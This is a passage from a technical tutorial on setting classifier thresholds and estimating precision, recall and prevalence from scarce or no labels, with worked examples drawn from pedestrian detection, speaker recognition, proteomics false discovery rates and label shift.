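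The probability that a threshold meets a joint requirement is low at both ends of the score scale, because precision is too low at low thresholds and recall is too low at high ones. In the running example, thresholds between 2.75 and 3.00 give a precision and a recall of at least 0.50. If the negatives' mean were 0.6 and the positives' mean 2.9, no threshold would meet this requirement. Even the best threshold can therefore have a modest probability of success. A low probability at every threshold can mean that the requirement is impossible or that the estimates are too uncertain to tell. More labels would raise the highest probability only in the second case.

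Welinder and colleagues demonstrate the method with the pedestrian detector ChnFtrs on the Caltech images, using 100 labels. They define several requirements, such as precision and recall both above 0.5, and plot the probability of meeting each one against the threshold. A user can read a new threshold from these curves. But the demonstration covers only one detector and one dataset, and they do not report how often thresholds chosen this way met the requirement.

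### Searching many thresholds favors lucky ones

A threshold can look good because the classifier separates the classes well at that score, or because the labeled sample happens to contain few negatives above it. The more thresholds we try, the more likely we are to find one that looks good by chance. If each of 20 inadequate thresholds had an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

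This kind of luck can make a threshold miss its requirement much more than half the time. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) tested a common procedure for finding rare items, such as video frames that show a hummingbird. The procedure labels a random sample and picks the lowest threshold that reaches the required precision on that sample. When the requirement was 90%, more than half of 100 runs had a true precision below 65%, and some were as low as 20%.

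The standard correction is to make each test stricter. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, prove that if each inadequate threshold passes its test with probability at most α, then choosing the lowest passing threshold out of k candidates picks an inadequate one with probability at most kα. With 100 candidates, keeping the total risk to 5% means testing each at 0.05%, which gives up a lot of recall. They lose less recall by testing thresholds from highest to lowest and stopping at the first one that fails. To end up at an inadequate threshold, the search must first wrongly pass the highest inadequate one, so the risk is at most α however many candidates there are.

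Some systems that advertise a guarantee leave out the correction. Marchant and colleagues audited cascades that filter documents with a cheap language model and send doubtful ones to a stronger model. With a 95% precision and recall requirement and a permitted failure rate of 5%, LOTUS failed significantly more often than permitted on 90.5% of 42 benchmarks, and ScaleDoc did so on 64.3%. They list uncorrected searches among the flaws of both systems but did not measure how much each flaw contributed. LOTUS also estimates its uncertainty from the spread of the labels. If all the highest-scoring labeled items happen to be positive, the spread is zero and LOTUS treats its estimate as certain.

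Whether SPE needs a correction is debatable. If its curves and prior are right, each probability already accounts for all the data, and choosing the threshold with the highest probability does not make that probability wrong. Marchant and colleagues reject this kind of defense for another system, Stretto, which uses Bayesian intervals. They argue that evaluating a choice on the sample used to make it gives an overly optimistic result. They want a guarantee that holds over repeated samples whatever the truth is. SPE offers no such guarantee, because a Bayesian probability averages over possible truths, weighted by the prior. SPE's two smooth curves limit the effect of chance by linking the estimates at neighboring thresholds, but if the curves are wrong, the search will favor thresholds where the error makes performance look best.

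### Precision can fall again at high thresholds

It seems natural that a higher threshold always improves precision. Shiu and Gatsonis (2008), in *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, work out when this is true. Raising the threshold slightly removes some flagged positives and some flagged negatives. Precision rises if it removes a larger share of the flagged negatives than of the flagged positives:

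p₁(τ) / R(τ) ≤ p₀(τ) / F(τ)

If the scores of positives and negatives each follow a normal curve, and the positives have the higher mean, precision rises with the threshold at every point only if both curves have the same standard deviation. If the negatives have the wider curve, precision rises to a single peak and then falls.

Suppose the negatives' scores in the new dataset had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Precision would peak at 0.26, at a threshold of about 4.6, where recall is 0.05, and would fall to 0.18 at a threshold of 6. No threshold could reach a precision of 0.80. A program written on the assumption that precision always rises with the threshold would keep raising the threshold, flagging fewer and fewer items without ever meeting the requirement.

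SPE can run into this even with the curves that Welinder and colleagues used for the INRIA photographs, a gamma distribution for the negatives and a normal one for the positives. A gamma distribution's right tail thins out more slowly than a normal's, so at high enough scores the model treats nearly every item as negative. Whether this happens within the range of actual scores depends on the fit.

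The drop may come from the fitted curves rather than the classifier. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, discuss an extreme case in radiology, where a fitted curve implies that a reader does worse than chance at some thresholds. They cite Pan and Metz, who found that such "hooks" do not appear in fits to reliable datasets. Zeighami and colleagues plotted true precision on six real datasets and found that it rose with the threshold, with few reversals. A fitted drop is therefore a reason to check the curves before concluding that the highest-scoring items are mostly negative.

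Another remedy is to choose curves that cannot produce the drop. Search engine research has a similar rule, that a document with a higher score should be more likely to be relevant. *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019) notes that a published mixture model of search scores breaks this rule. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) instead uses two log-normal curves, which it describes as following the rule and fitting better than the alternatives. But the logarithm of a log-normal score is normal, so by Shiu and Gatsonis's result, precision rises everywhere only if both classes have the same spread on the logarithmic scale. The model therefore has to require equal spreads, which may make it fit worse elsewhere.

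### The threshold often lies where there is little data

A strict precision requirement puts the threshold far into the tail of the negatives' score distribution. In the running example, only about 17 of the 9,800 negatives score above 3.43. The rest almost entirely determine the fitted curve, and the curve's shape then sets the estimate of how many negatives fall in the tail.

Suppose the negatives really follow a logistic curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the normal one. The two curves are similar in the middle, with 16% of the normal curve and 14% of the logistic curve lying more than one standard deviation above the mean. But only 0.17% of the normal curve lies above the threshold of 3.43, compared with 0.49% of the logistic curve, so the true precision at that threshold would be 0.58, not 0.80.

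Labeling a random sample is unlikely to reveal this. With the logistic curve, about 115 of the 10,000 items score above the threshold, so a random sample of 100 contains about one of them on average and has a 31% chance of containing none. SPE's probability doesn't account for this risk either, because every posterior draw uses the same family of curves. SPE could give a 95% probability that the threshold meets a requirement when it actually misses by 20 points. Labeling items near and above the proposed threshold is a more direct check, and with enough labels there, one can certify a threshold without assuming any curves.

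### Choosing the threshold by cost

Instead of fixing precision or recall, a user can state how bad each kind of mistake is. Let a false positive cost c₁ and a missed positive cost c₂. If an item has probability q of being positive, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)c₁, and not flagging it has an expected cost of qc₂. Flagging is cheaper when

q > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag every item whose probability of being positive is above 0.10. This rule gives a score threshold of 1.50 on the source dataset and 2.43 on the new one. At the new threshold, recall is 0.72 and precision is 0.35.

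The same rule in terms of the score distributions is

p₁(τ) / p₀(τ) = [c₁ / c₂] × [(1 − π) / π]

A precision requirement fixes the ratio of the areas of the two curves above the threshold, while a cost rule fixes the ratio of their heights at the threshold. Precision is an average over all flagged items, so it is usually higher than the lowest-scoring item's probability of being positive. A threshold of 3.43 gives a precision of 0.80, but an item at that threshold has a probability of 0.58. Flagging only items with a probability above 0.80 would raise the threshold to 3.86 and precision to 0.91, but lower recall to 0.19.

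Welinder and colleagues get the probabilities that the cost rule needs by averaging each unlabeled item's filled-in label over SPE's posterior draws. The expected cost depends only on this average, so the user does not also have to choose a confidence level. The estimates still have to be accurate near the threshold, but the cost threshold in this example is 2.43, where there is much more data than at 3.43.

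A cost rule always gives an answer, but it may be to flag nothing. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* shows that, with two normal curves, the best threshold can be infinite. In the example where the negatives have the wider score distribution, no item's probability of being positive exceeds 0.27, so if both kinds of error have equal cost, flagging nothing gives the lowest expected cost.

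Costs can be hard to state, and the threshold with the lowest expected cost may still have a precision that users won't accept. Ratigan and colleagues note that hospital staff who get too many false alarms may begin to ignore every alarm, and a missed positive then has the same cost whether or not the system flagged it. They therefore compare costs only among classifiers that meet a minimum precision and don't exceed a maximum number of alarms.

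## Can the distributions be recovered with no labels at all?

In general, the scores alone cannot determine the two distributions. Suppose 80% of the items in a new dataset score low, 15% score in the middle and 5% score high, and the user flags only the high scores. The same histogram fits all of these accounts of which items are positive:

| Positive items | Prevalence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
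| All the high scores | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| All the high and middle scores | 20% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half of the high scores | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1 |

More unlabeled data would not help. Another million items would give more exact estimates of the 80%, 15% and 5% shares, but the accounts agree on those shares and differ only in the labels. Precision, recall and prevalence are therefore not identifiable here, meaning that even unlimited unlabeled data would not determine them. Any precision fits the histogram, and if precision is 1, any recall from 0.05 upward fits too.

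SPE, the method of Welinder and colleagues, would have the same problem if its curves could take any shape. All three accounts would then give every unlabeled score the same density, so with no labels the posterior would favor one of them only because the prior did. If both distributions can change in any way, only labels can show which account is right. Without labels, we need a further assumption or another source of data.

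### Assuming a family of curves

SPE works by assuming that each class's scores follow a standard curve. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) restates a 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins on when this works. A mixture of finitely many curves from one family determines the curves and their weights, apart from which curve belongs to which class, if and only if the family is linearly independent, meaning that no curve in it is a weighted sum of finitely many others, even with negative weights.

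Normal curves meet this condition, so unlimited scores from a mixture of two different normal curves would determine both curves and the prevalence. Flat curves don't meet it, because a flat curve from 0 to 2 is half of a flat curve from 0 to 1 plus half of one from 1 to 2. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 2 could therefore come from one class or from two. The three-bin example fails for a similar reason. Three numbers describe a distribution over three bins, so any four such distributions are linearly dependent.

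The theorem assumes that the scores come from the family. If there are no positives and the negatives' scores follow a skewed curve, two normal curves will usually fit better than one, and the fit will include a class of positives that does not exist.

### Starting from a known sample of one class

In some fields, confirmed examples of one class are much easier to collect than examples of the other. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the example of laboratory tests of what a protein does. A test that detects an activity is generally conclusive, but one that detects nothing may have missed an activity the protein has.

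If the confirmed positives score like the positives in the new dataset, the share of them above a threshold gives the recall, R. We can also see what share of all items the classifier flags, q, without any labels. Since q = πR + (1 − π)F, Jain and colleagues get

F = (q − πR) / (1 − π)

precision = πR / q

The only unknown on the right is the prevalence, π. An error in π causes a proportional error in precision. In the running example's new dataset, a threshold of 2 flags 8.2% of the items, and recall is 0.84. Precision is then 0.20 if prevalence is 2% and 0.41 if it is 4%.

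The known sample also limits how high prevalence can be. Precision cannot exceed 1, so π cannot exceed q / R. Every threshold gives its own limit:

| Threshold | Items flagged out of 10,000 | Recall | Highest possible prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 823 | 0.84 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 161 | 0.50 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 34 | 0.16 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.02 | 2.0% |

The limit equals the true prevalence divided by the precision at that threshold, so it approaches the true 2% as precision approaches 100%. But by then it depends on only a handful of items.

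There is no matching lower limit. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that if one prevalence fits the data, every smaller one does too, because we can count some of the positives as negatives. On the new dataset, a prevalence of 1% fits if the negatives' curve has a small bump around a score of 3 that contains the other half of the positives. We have no sample of pure negatives to rule out the bump.

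### A range of scores that only one class reaches

Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming there is no such bump. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, credit this assumption, called irreducibility, to Blanchard and colleagues (2010). When the known sample consists of positives, irreducibility means the negatives' distribution is not itself a mixture containing some share of the positives' distribution. With smooth score curves, this holds if negatives become vanishingly rare compared with positives somewhere on the scale, so that an item there is almost certainly positive. Under irreducibility, the lowest of the limits q / R is the true prevalence, and finding it is called mixture proportion estimation.

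Irreducibility can hold even when negatives can reach every score. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that it can hold for two normal curves with different means if the known class's variance is at least as large as the other's. The running example meets this condition because both classes have a standard deviation of 1.

The condition would fail if the negatives' standard deviation were 1.5, as in the earlier example where precision falls at high thresholds. No item would have more than a 0.27 probability of being positive, so the lowest upper limit on prevalence would be 0.02 / 0.27, or 7.4%. A user who took this as the prevalence would overestimate it almost fourfold. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes the same upward bias when a naive method matches known positives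 to an unlabeled dataset and the classes overlap.

A sample of negatives would work better in this case. The negatives have the wider curve, so there are almost no positives among the lowest scores. But prevalence would then have to be estimated by subtracting the negatives' share, which is 98% here, from 100%. An error of one percentage point in that share would change the estimated prevalence from 2% to 1% or 3%.

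*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general condition that covers some cases where irreducibility fails. It requires knowing the highest probability of being positive among all items. Multiplying this probability by the lowest limit gives the prevalence, here 0.27 × 7.4% = 2%. Hirose and colleagues object that this probability is usually unavailable.

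Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that unlabeled scores cannot show whether irreducibility holds. In the example with wide negatives, a user with a known sample of positives finds a limit of 7.4%. The data would be identical if prevalence were 7.4% and the highest scores were purely positive.

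Both of these 2026 papers instead use a condition that can be tested to some extent. Hirose and colleagues start with two unlabeled datasets that have different prevalences but the same distribution within each class. They also need two features that are independent of each other within a class. In a mixed dataset, the two features are correlated anyway, because an item that is high on one is more likely to be positive and so more likely to be high on the other. If the features are independent in both classes, their covariance is

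π(1 − π)Δ₁Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the positives' and the negatives' means on each feature. The covariance is zero only if π is 0 or 1, which means that only one class is present.

The method therefore combines the two datasets in different proportions, with negative weights allowed, until the dependence disappears. If the prevalence is 30% in the first dataset and 10% in the second, then 1.5 times the second minus 0.5 times the first cancels the positives and leaves only negatives. 4.5 times the first minus 3.5 times the second leaves only positives. The two pairs of weights determine both prevalences. The estimates get noisier as the prevalences get closer together, because the squared difference between the prevalences is in the denominator of the variance.

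Kanamori and colleagues extend this idea to more than two classes. They check each recovered class on data that the fit did not use, and treat strong remaining dependence between its features as evidence against that class. Passing the check does not prove that the real classes have independent features. With classifier scores, the natural pair of features would be the scores of two classifiers, but classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores would not be independent within each class.

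### What the flagged share settles by itself

If positives are rare, we can estimate the false positive rate without labels, curves or a known sample. We only need an upper limit p on prevalence. The formula F = (q − πR) / (1 − π) still contains the unknown recall, but recall must be between 0 and 1. F is lowest when R is 1, which gives (q − π) / (1 − π), and this gets smaller as π rises. F is highest when R is 0, which gives q / (1 − π), and this gets larger as π rises. Both extremes therefore occur at π = p, and F lies between

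(q − p) / (1 − p) and q / (1 − p)

If p is larger than q, the lower end is 0.

Suppose at most 0.1% of the items are positive and the classifier flags 1% of all items. The false positive rate is then between about 0.901% and 1.001%. To keep it at or below 1%, the user can raise the threshold until the classifier flags at most 0.999% of the items.

For this dataset, these limits follow from simple arithmetic and have no sampling error, but the flagged share will vary by chance on later data.

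The range of possible false positive rates widens quickly as positives become more common. In the three-bin example, the classifier flags 5% of the items. If prevalence could be as high as 20%, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 6.25%.

The same limit on prevalence caps precision at p / q, because the classifier cannot flag more positives than there are. If it flags 1% of the items and at most 0.1% are positive, at most one flag in ten is correct. A user can therefore sometimes prove that a threshold misses a precision requirement. In the running example's new dataset, a user who knows that prevalence is at most 3% can conclude that the threshold of 2 gives a precision of at most 0.36, below the required 0.80. But a user can never prove from the flagged share that a precision or recall requirement is met, because the flagged items might all be negatives.

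### Two normal curves and millions of speaker scores

A speaker recognizer compares two recordings and gives a higher score the more likely it is that the same person is speaking in both. The positives are the pairs of recordings from the same speaker. The scores can change with the language, the microphone or the phone network.

In *Generative Modelling for Unsupervised Score Calibration*, Brümmer and Garcia-Romero (2013) tried to recalibrate such systems using only unlabeled scores. They used EM to fit two normal curves with the same standard deviation, estimating the two means, the standard deviation and the prevalence. They identified the positives' curve by requiring it to have the higher mean. Because the curves are equally wide, precision always rises with the threshold in this model.

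They used two collections of recordings. DAC had about 7 million unlabeled pairs, about 4% of them positive, and ABC had about 42 million, about 0.07% of them positive. They tested the results on separate labeled pairs, about 400,000 for DAC and 9 million for ABC.

For each of four assumed prevalences π′, they set the threshold by the cost rule with equal costs for both kinds of error. They then computed a normalized cost:

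[π′ × (1 − R) + (1 − π′) × F] / min(π′, 1 − π′)

A cost of 1 is no better than the cost of accepting every pair or rejecting every pair, whichever is lower. In the table, "supervised" means the fit used the same scores with their labels. "Mismatched" means it used labeled scores from recordings at least ten years older. "Best possible" is the threshold with the lowest cost on the test pairs.

| π′ | DAC, mismatched | DAC, supervised | DAC, unlabeled | DAC, best possible | ABC, supervised | ABC, unlabeled | ABC, best possible |
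|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

On DAC, the unlabeled fit was far better than the mismatched one and close to the best possible. It beat the supervised fit at three of the four prevalences. Brümmer and Garcia-Romero suspect label errors, because some speakers had registered more than once, so some same-speaker pairs counted as negatives.

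On ABC, the unlabeled fit was slightly worse than the supervised one, and at π′ = 0.5 its cost was almost twice the best possible. At that prevalence, the threshold is halfway between the two classes' means. Both fits put the negatives' mean at −5.9, but the supervised fit put the positives' mean at 8.2 and the unlabeled fit put it at 9.9. The unlabeled fit therefore set the threshold at 2.0 instead of about 1.2 and missed more positives.

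EM could also have given a much worse answer, depending on where it started. When Brümmer and Garcia-Romero plotted the log-likelihood for ABC, it had two peaks at different prevalences, and EM can stop at either. The peaks looked about equally high, but the log-likelihood is a sum over 42 million scores. If one peak were higher by a millionth per score, its likelihood would be e⁴² times as high. When they plotted the likelihood itself, only one sharp peak was left.

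Because that peak is sharp, the error bars are tiny. The error bar for the positives' mean on ABC is 0.02, yet the unlabeled estimate differs from the supervised one by 1.7, or about 75 error bars. The error bars measure how precisely the scores determine the parameters if the two normal curves are correct, but not whether the curves are correct.

The fitted curves also make the recognizer look too accurate. On ABC's calibration pairs, its equal error rate was 2.38%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of positives it misses equals the share of negatives it flags. The unlabeled fit implies about 0.3% and the supervised fit about 0.7%, so most of the discrepancy comes from the shape of the curves, not the missing labels. A fit can therefore give a good threshold for a cost rule and still be badly wrong about the recall and precision at that threshold.

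In another test, Brümmer and Garcia-Romero removed all the pairs labeled positive before fitting, and the costs hardly changed. On ABC, the fitted model still had a second class, with about 0.005% of the pairs and a mean of 9.6. They suggest these were mislabeled positives. The mean is close to the earlier 9.9, which supports this, but negative scores with a thicker tail than a normal distribution could also look like a small second class.

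They were surprised that the method worked, and they warn against applying it blindly to other data, recommending a Bayesian analysis like theirs each time. Such an analysis would reveal a second peak or a flat likelihood, but their own error bars did not show that their estimate of the positives' mean was wrong. Their recognizers were also an easy case, with the two means more than four standard deviations apart. In the running example's new dataset, the means are only 2.5 standard deviations apart.

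### Peptides, decoys and the bootstrap

Biologists identify the proteins in a sample by cutting them into short chains called peptides and measuring each peptide's spectrum with a mass spectrometer. A search program compares each spectrum with a database of known peptides and returns the best match with a score. Many of these matches are wrong, because the spectra are noisy or the right peptide is not in the database. The correct matches are the positives. A traditional rule was to accept every match above the same fixed score in every experiment.

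The program PeptideProphet refits the score distributions for every experiment. As Ma, Vitek and Nesvizhskii (2012) describe in *A statistical model-building perspective to identification of MS/MS spectra with PeptideProphet*, PeptideProphet first combines several outputs of the search program into one score. It then uses EM to fit a normal curve to the correct matches and a gamma curve to the incorrect ones, separately for each peptide charge.

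Users choose a cutoff to reach a target false discovery rate, often 1%. PeptideProphet can calculate this rate from the fitted curves and prevalence, as one minus precision, or it can average the estimated probabilities of error over the matches that score above the cutoff. In a blood plasma dataset, a cutoff of 1 gave an estimated false discovery rate of 8.3%, although a match with a score of 1 had a 15.6% chance of being wrong. The false discovery rate was much higher than the false positive rate, which was 0.4%, because correct matches are rare.

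In this dataset, the estimated false discovery rate rose from 1.490% at a cutoff of 3.8 to 1.504% at the stricter cutoff of 4. SPE can produce the same fall in precision at high thresholds with these two curves. Ma and colleagues avoid it by giving each match a q-value, the lowest estimated false discovery rate among all cutoffs that would accept the match.

PeptideProphet can also use decoys, which are made-up peptide sequences, usually real ones reversed. The user adds them to the database, and any match between a spectrum and a decoy is known to be incorrect, so decoys provide labeled negatives without anyone labeling them. During EM, a decoy match keeps an error probability of 1 and contributes only to the curve for incorrect matches, as a labeled negative does in SPE.

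In the plasma data, the decoys for charge 2 peptides showed that most matches scoring between 0 and 1 were probably wrong, and the fit might not have reflected this without them. For charge 3, the decoys shifted the curve for incorrect matches slightly to the right, which moved the curve for correct matches much further right. A small change in one curve can produce a large change in the other when they overlap this much.

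With enough decoys, one can estimate the score curve for incorrect matches without assuming its shape. *Transfer posterior error probability estimation for peptide identification* (Yi, Gong and Fu, 2020) describes a later version of PeptideProphet that builds this curve directly from the decoys' scores, then estimates the prevalence and the curve for correct matches. This method instead assumes that decoys score like wrong matches to real peptides.

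Yi and colleagues also point out that a cutoff that is right for all matches together can be wrong for a subgroup, such as peptides with a particular chemical modification. A small subgroup has too few matches for its own fit, so they measure how the subgroup's share of the decoys changes with the score and use this to adapt the overall curve for incorrect matches. On simulated and real data, this gave more accurate error probabilities than using the overall fit or fitting the subgroup separately.

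Even a fit to a whole experiment can depend on a few matches. Ma and colleagues check for this with the bootstrap, refitting the curves to a random sample of matches drawn with replacement and of the same size as the original dataset. They recommend repeating this at least 100 to 500 times to see how much the parameters vary. With 300 repetitions on the plasma data, the mean and standard deviation of the correct matches varied much more for charge 2 than for charge 3. For charge 2, only a few matches with scores between 2 and 8 determined the curve.

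Like SPE's posterior draws, every bootstrap fit uses the same type of curve, so if that type doesn't fit the data, the answer can be stable but wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore also recommend comparing the curves with the histogram by eye. This check matters most in the right tail of the incorrect matches and the left tail of the correct ones, where the borderline matches are.

### Do these tools hold their stated false discovery rates?

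Most widely used proteomics programs now set the cutoff by counting decoys, often without fitting curves. If a wrong match is equally likely to hit a decoy or a real sequence, the number of decoys above the cutoff estimates the number of wrong matches to real sequences. He, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, proved that the usual estimate is conservative at any fixed cutoff but does not strictly guarantee the rate when it is used to choose the cutoff. A slight change to the formula does give a guarantee for lists of peptides. The corrected rule accepts the longest list, ranked by score, for which

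(D + 1) / T ≤ stated rate

where D is the number of decoys in the list and T the number of real sequences. The added 1 prevents a lucky start from looking perfect. With 50 real matches and no decoys, the usual estimate is 0, but the corrected one is 2%. At a stated rate of 1%, the rule therefore accepts nothing until it can include at least 100 real matches.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that wrong matches are as likely to hit decoys as real targets, and programs can break this assumption without users noticing. *Verifiable FDR Diagnostics for Proteomics* (R-universe, 2026) describes an R package that tests the assumption and checks how stable the cutoff is and how much data in the tail supports it.

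Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, audited popular programs with a method called entrapment. They added sequences that could not be in the sample to the database without telling the program which ones they were. Any accepted match to such a sequence is a false discovery. If E is the number of accepted entrapment matches and T the number of accepted matches to the original sequences, then the true error share is at least

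E / (T + E)

This leaves out the wrong matches to the original sequences. With equal numbers of entrapment and original sequences, there should be at most about one such wrong match for each entrapment match, so doubling the estimate gives an upper limit. For example, if a program accepts 1,000 matches and 8 are entrapments, the error share is between 0.8% and 1.6%, so we cannot tell whether the program kept errors to 1%. Wen and colleagues also developed a tighter upper limit that pairs each original sequence with a shuffled copy of itself.

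In a review of 17 earlier studies that had used entrapment, only three had used it correctly. A common mistake was to treat a lower limit below 1% as proof that the program was accurate.

In their own tests, they first examined four programs for an established technique, in which the instrument selects individual peptides to break up and measure. The estimated error shares of these programs were close to the stated rates. They then tested three programs for a newer technique, in which the instrument breaks up many peptides at once and the spectra overlap. The table shows the number of datasets on which each program kept to a stated rate of 1%, and includes results for lists of whole proteins.

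| Program | Peptides: held / unclear / exceeded | Proteins: held / unclear / exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Spectronaut | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 10 |

The worst results for peptides came from single cells, which provide very little material. The error share was between 2.3% and 4.7% for DIA-NN and between 3.8% and 7.6% for Spectronaut. On the same data, DIA-NN reported an estimated 48% more peptides than it would have at a true error share of 1%. For proteins, the upper limit on EncyclopeDIA's error share reached 9.1% on one dataset.

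One objection is that shuffled entrapment sequences resemble the shuffled decoys that many programs use, so the audit might miss the same errors the decoys miss. Wen and colleagues reply that the lower limit only requires the entrapment sequences to be absent from the sample. They relied mostly on that limit to identify the failures they reported.

*Benchmarking Software for DDA-PASEF Immunopeptidomics* reached a more favorable conclusion about programs that identify the peptides cells display to the immune system. It used sequences from thale cress, a plant, as entrapments and found no sign of bias. It also found that a 1% rate among matched spectra corresponded to 1.5% to 3.2% among distinct peptide forms, so a stated rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it refers to.

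In *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control in proteomics*, Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024) found that PeptideProphet substantially underestimated its false discovery rate in a small entrapment experiment with a known mixture of proteins. They used PeptideProphet's combined score but set the cutoff by counting decoys, so the result casts doubt on the score rather than on the fitted curves. They also found a design flaw in Percolator, a program that uses decoys to learn a better score. When several spectra come from the same peptide, Percolator can indirectly learn which matches are decoys, and the decoys then no longer behave like ordinary wrong matches. *FastSpel*, a method for predicting spectra, uses a revised version, Percolator-RESET, to avoid this.

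Decoys can also stop representing wrong matches when a program searches in two stages, first selecting plausible proteins from a huge database and then searching only those. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, explain that a real protein can pass the first stage because it is in the sample, while a decoy can pass only by chance. The smaller database therefore contains too few decoys, so most wrong matches in the second search land on real proteins and the decoy count underestimates them.

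The first search also drops separate entrapment sequences, so an ordinary audit would miss the problem too. Yi and Fu linked each entrapment sequence to a real protein so that the first search kept or dropped both together. With this audit, the usual two-stage search of human gut samples had an error share well above the stated rate. When they also linked the decoys to the real proteins, the error share fell to the stated rate, and the search still found substantially more peptides than a single-stage search.

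## What if only the share of positives has changed?

*Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) describes a program trained on insects from a forest to tell beetles from butterflies. It now has to sort insects from a meadow, where beetles are rarer. Beetles and butterflies from the meadow still look like those from the forest, so this is label shift. Both score distributions from the source dataset still hold, and only the prevalence, π, is unknown. We can measure those distributions on labeled source items instead of assuming a family of curves as SPE does.

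### Correcting the flagged share

The classifier flags a share q = πR + (1 − π)F of the new items. If we know the recall, R, and the false positive rate, F, from the source dataset, we can solve for the prevalence:

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

Suppose prevalence in the running example has fallen from 10% to 2% and nothing else has changed. At the threshold of 2, the classifier flags 391 of 10,000 items, or 3.91%. Recall is 84.1% and the false positive rate is 2.28%, so the estimated prevalence is (3.91 − 2.28) / (84.1 − 2.28) = 2.0%. The uncorrected flagged share is almost twice the true prevalence.

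The correction can also raise the estimated share of positives. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and they suspect that the real rate is higher. If the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.02%, for example, the formula gives a rate of 6.2%.

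Epidemiologists used this correction as early as 1966. Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of classes by replacing R and F with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to items of each true class. The method only counts labels, so it works even if the scores are poor estimates of probability. But R and F must differ, and a small difference between them magnifies every error in q. The estimate can also be negative, which happens when the classifier flags fewer items than the false positive rate alone would predict. With only 200 new items in the running example, the classifier has about a one in ten chance of flagging four or fewer, which is few enough to make the estimate negative.

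### Matching the whole histogram

The flagged share ignores how far above or below the threshold each item scores. A second estimator divides the scores into several ranges and looks for the blend of the two source distributions that best matches the new histogram. If a share aₖ of the source positives and bₖ of the source negatives fall in range k, we expect a share πaₖ + (1 − π)bₖ of the new items there. With tₖ new items in range k, the maximum likelihood estimate is the π that maximizes

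Σ tₖ log(πaₖ + (1 − π)bₖ)

Other versions minimize a distance between the two histograms, such as the Hellinger distance.

| Score | Source negatives | Source positives | Expected out of 10,000 items at 10% prevalence | Expected at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 7,595 | 8,250 |
| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 1,359 | 1,359 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.1% | 34.1% | 534 | 278 |
| Above 3 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 512 | 113 |

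The number of items scoring from 1 to 2 gives no information about prevalence, because positives and negatives land there equally often. The number scoring above 3 gives the most. If we know the source distributions exactly and have 10,000 new items, the standard error of the estimate is 0.19 percentage points with these four ranges and 0.24 with the flagged share alone. With the flagged share alone, we would need about 50% more items to get the same standard error as with the four ranges.

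In practice, aₖ and bₖ are also estimates. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, fit them jointly with π to the labeled and new counts, so their interval for prevalence reflects the uncertainty in both sets of counts. In one example, they estimate how many circulating viruses resist an antibody treatment by applying a classifier to the viruses' genetic sequences.

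### Updating prevalence with EM

The third estimator uses every score without grouping. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published it in 2002 as an application of EM. It needs cᵢ, the probability that item i would be positive if it came from the source dataset, and the source prevalence πₛ. It starts with π = πₛ and alternates between two steps:

- rᵢ = (π/πₛ)cᵢ / [(π/πₛ)cᵢ + ((1 − π)/(1 − πₛ))(1 − cᵢ)]
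- π = Σrᵢ / N

The first step recomputes each item's probability of being positive using the current prevalence estimate, and the second averages these probabilities over the N new items to update that estimate. The score curves stay fixed, whereas the EM algorithm for a full mixture also re-estimates them.

In a large sample from the running example, the estimate goes from 10% to 4.3%, 2.8%, 2.3% and 2.1%, then settles at 2.0%. The 4.3% after the first round is the plain average of the source probabilities, which many people would take as the prevalence. Ziegler and Czyż prove that with two classes this average always understates the change, so it is too high when prevalence has fallen and too low when it has risen.

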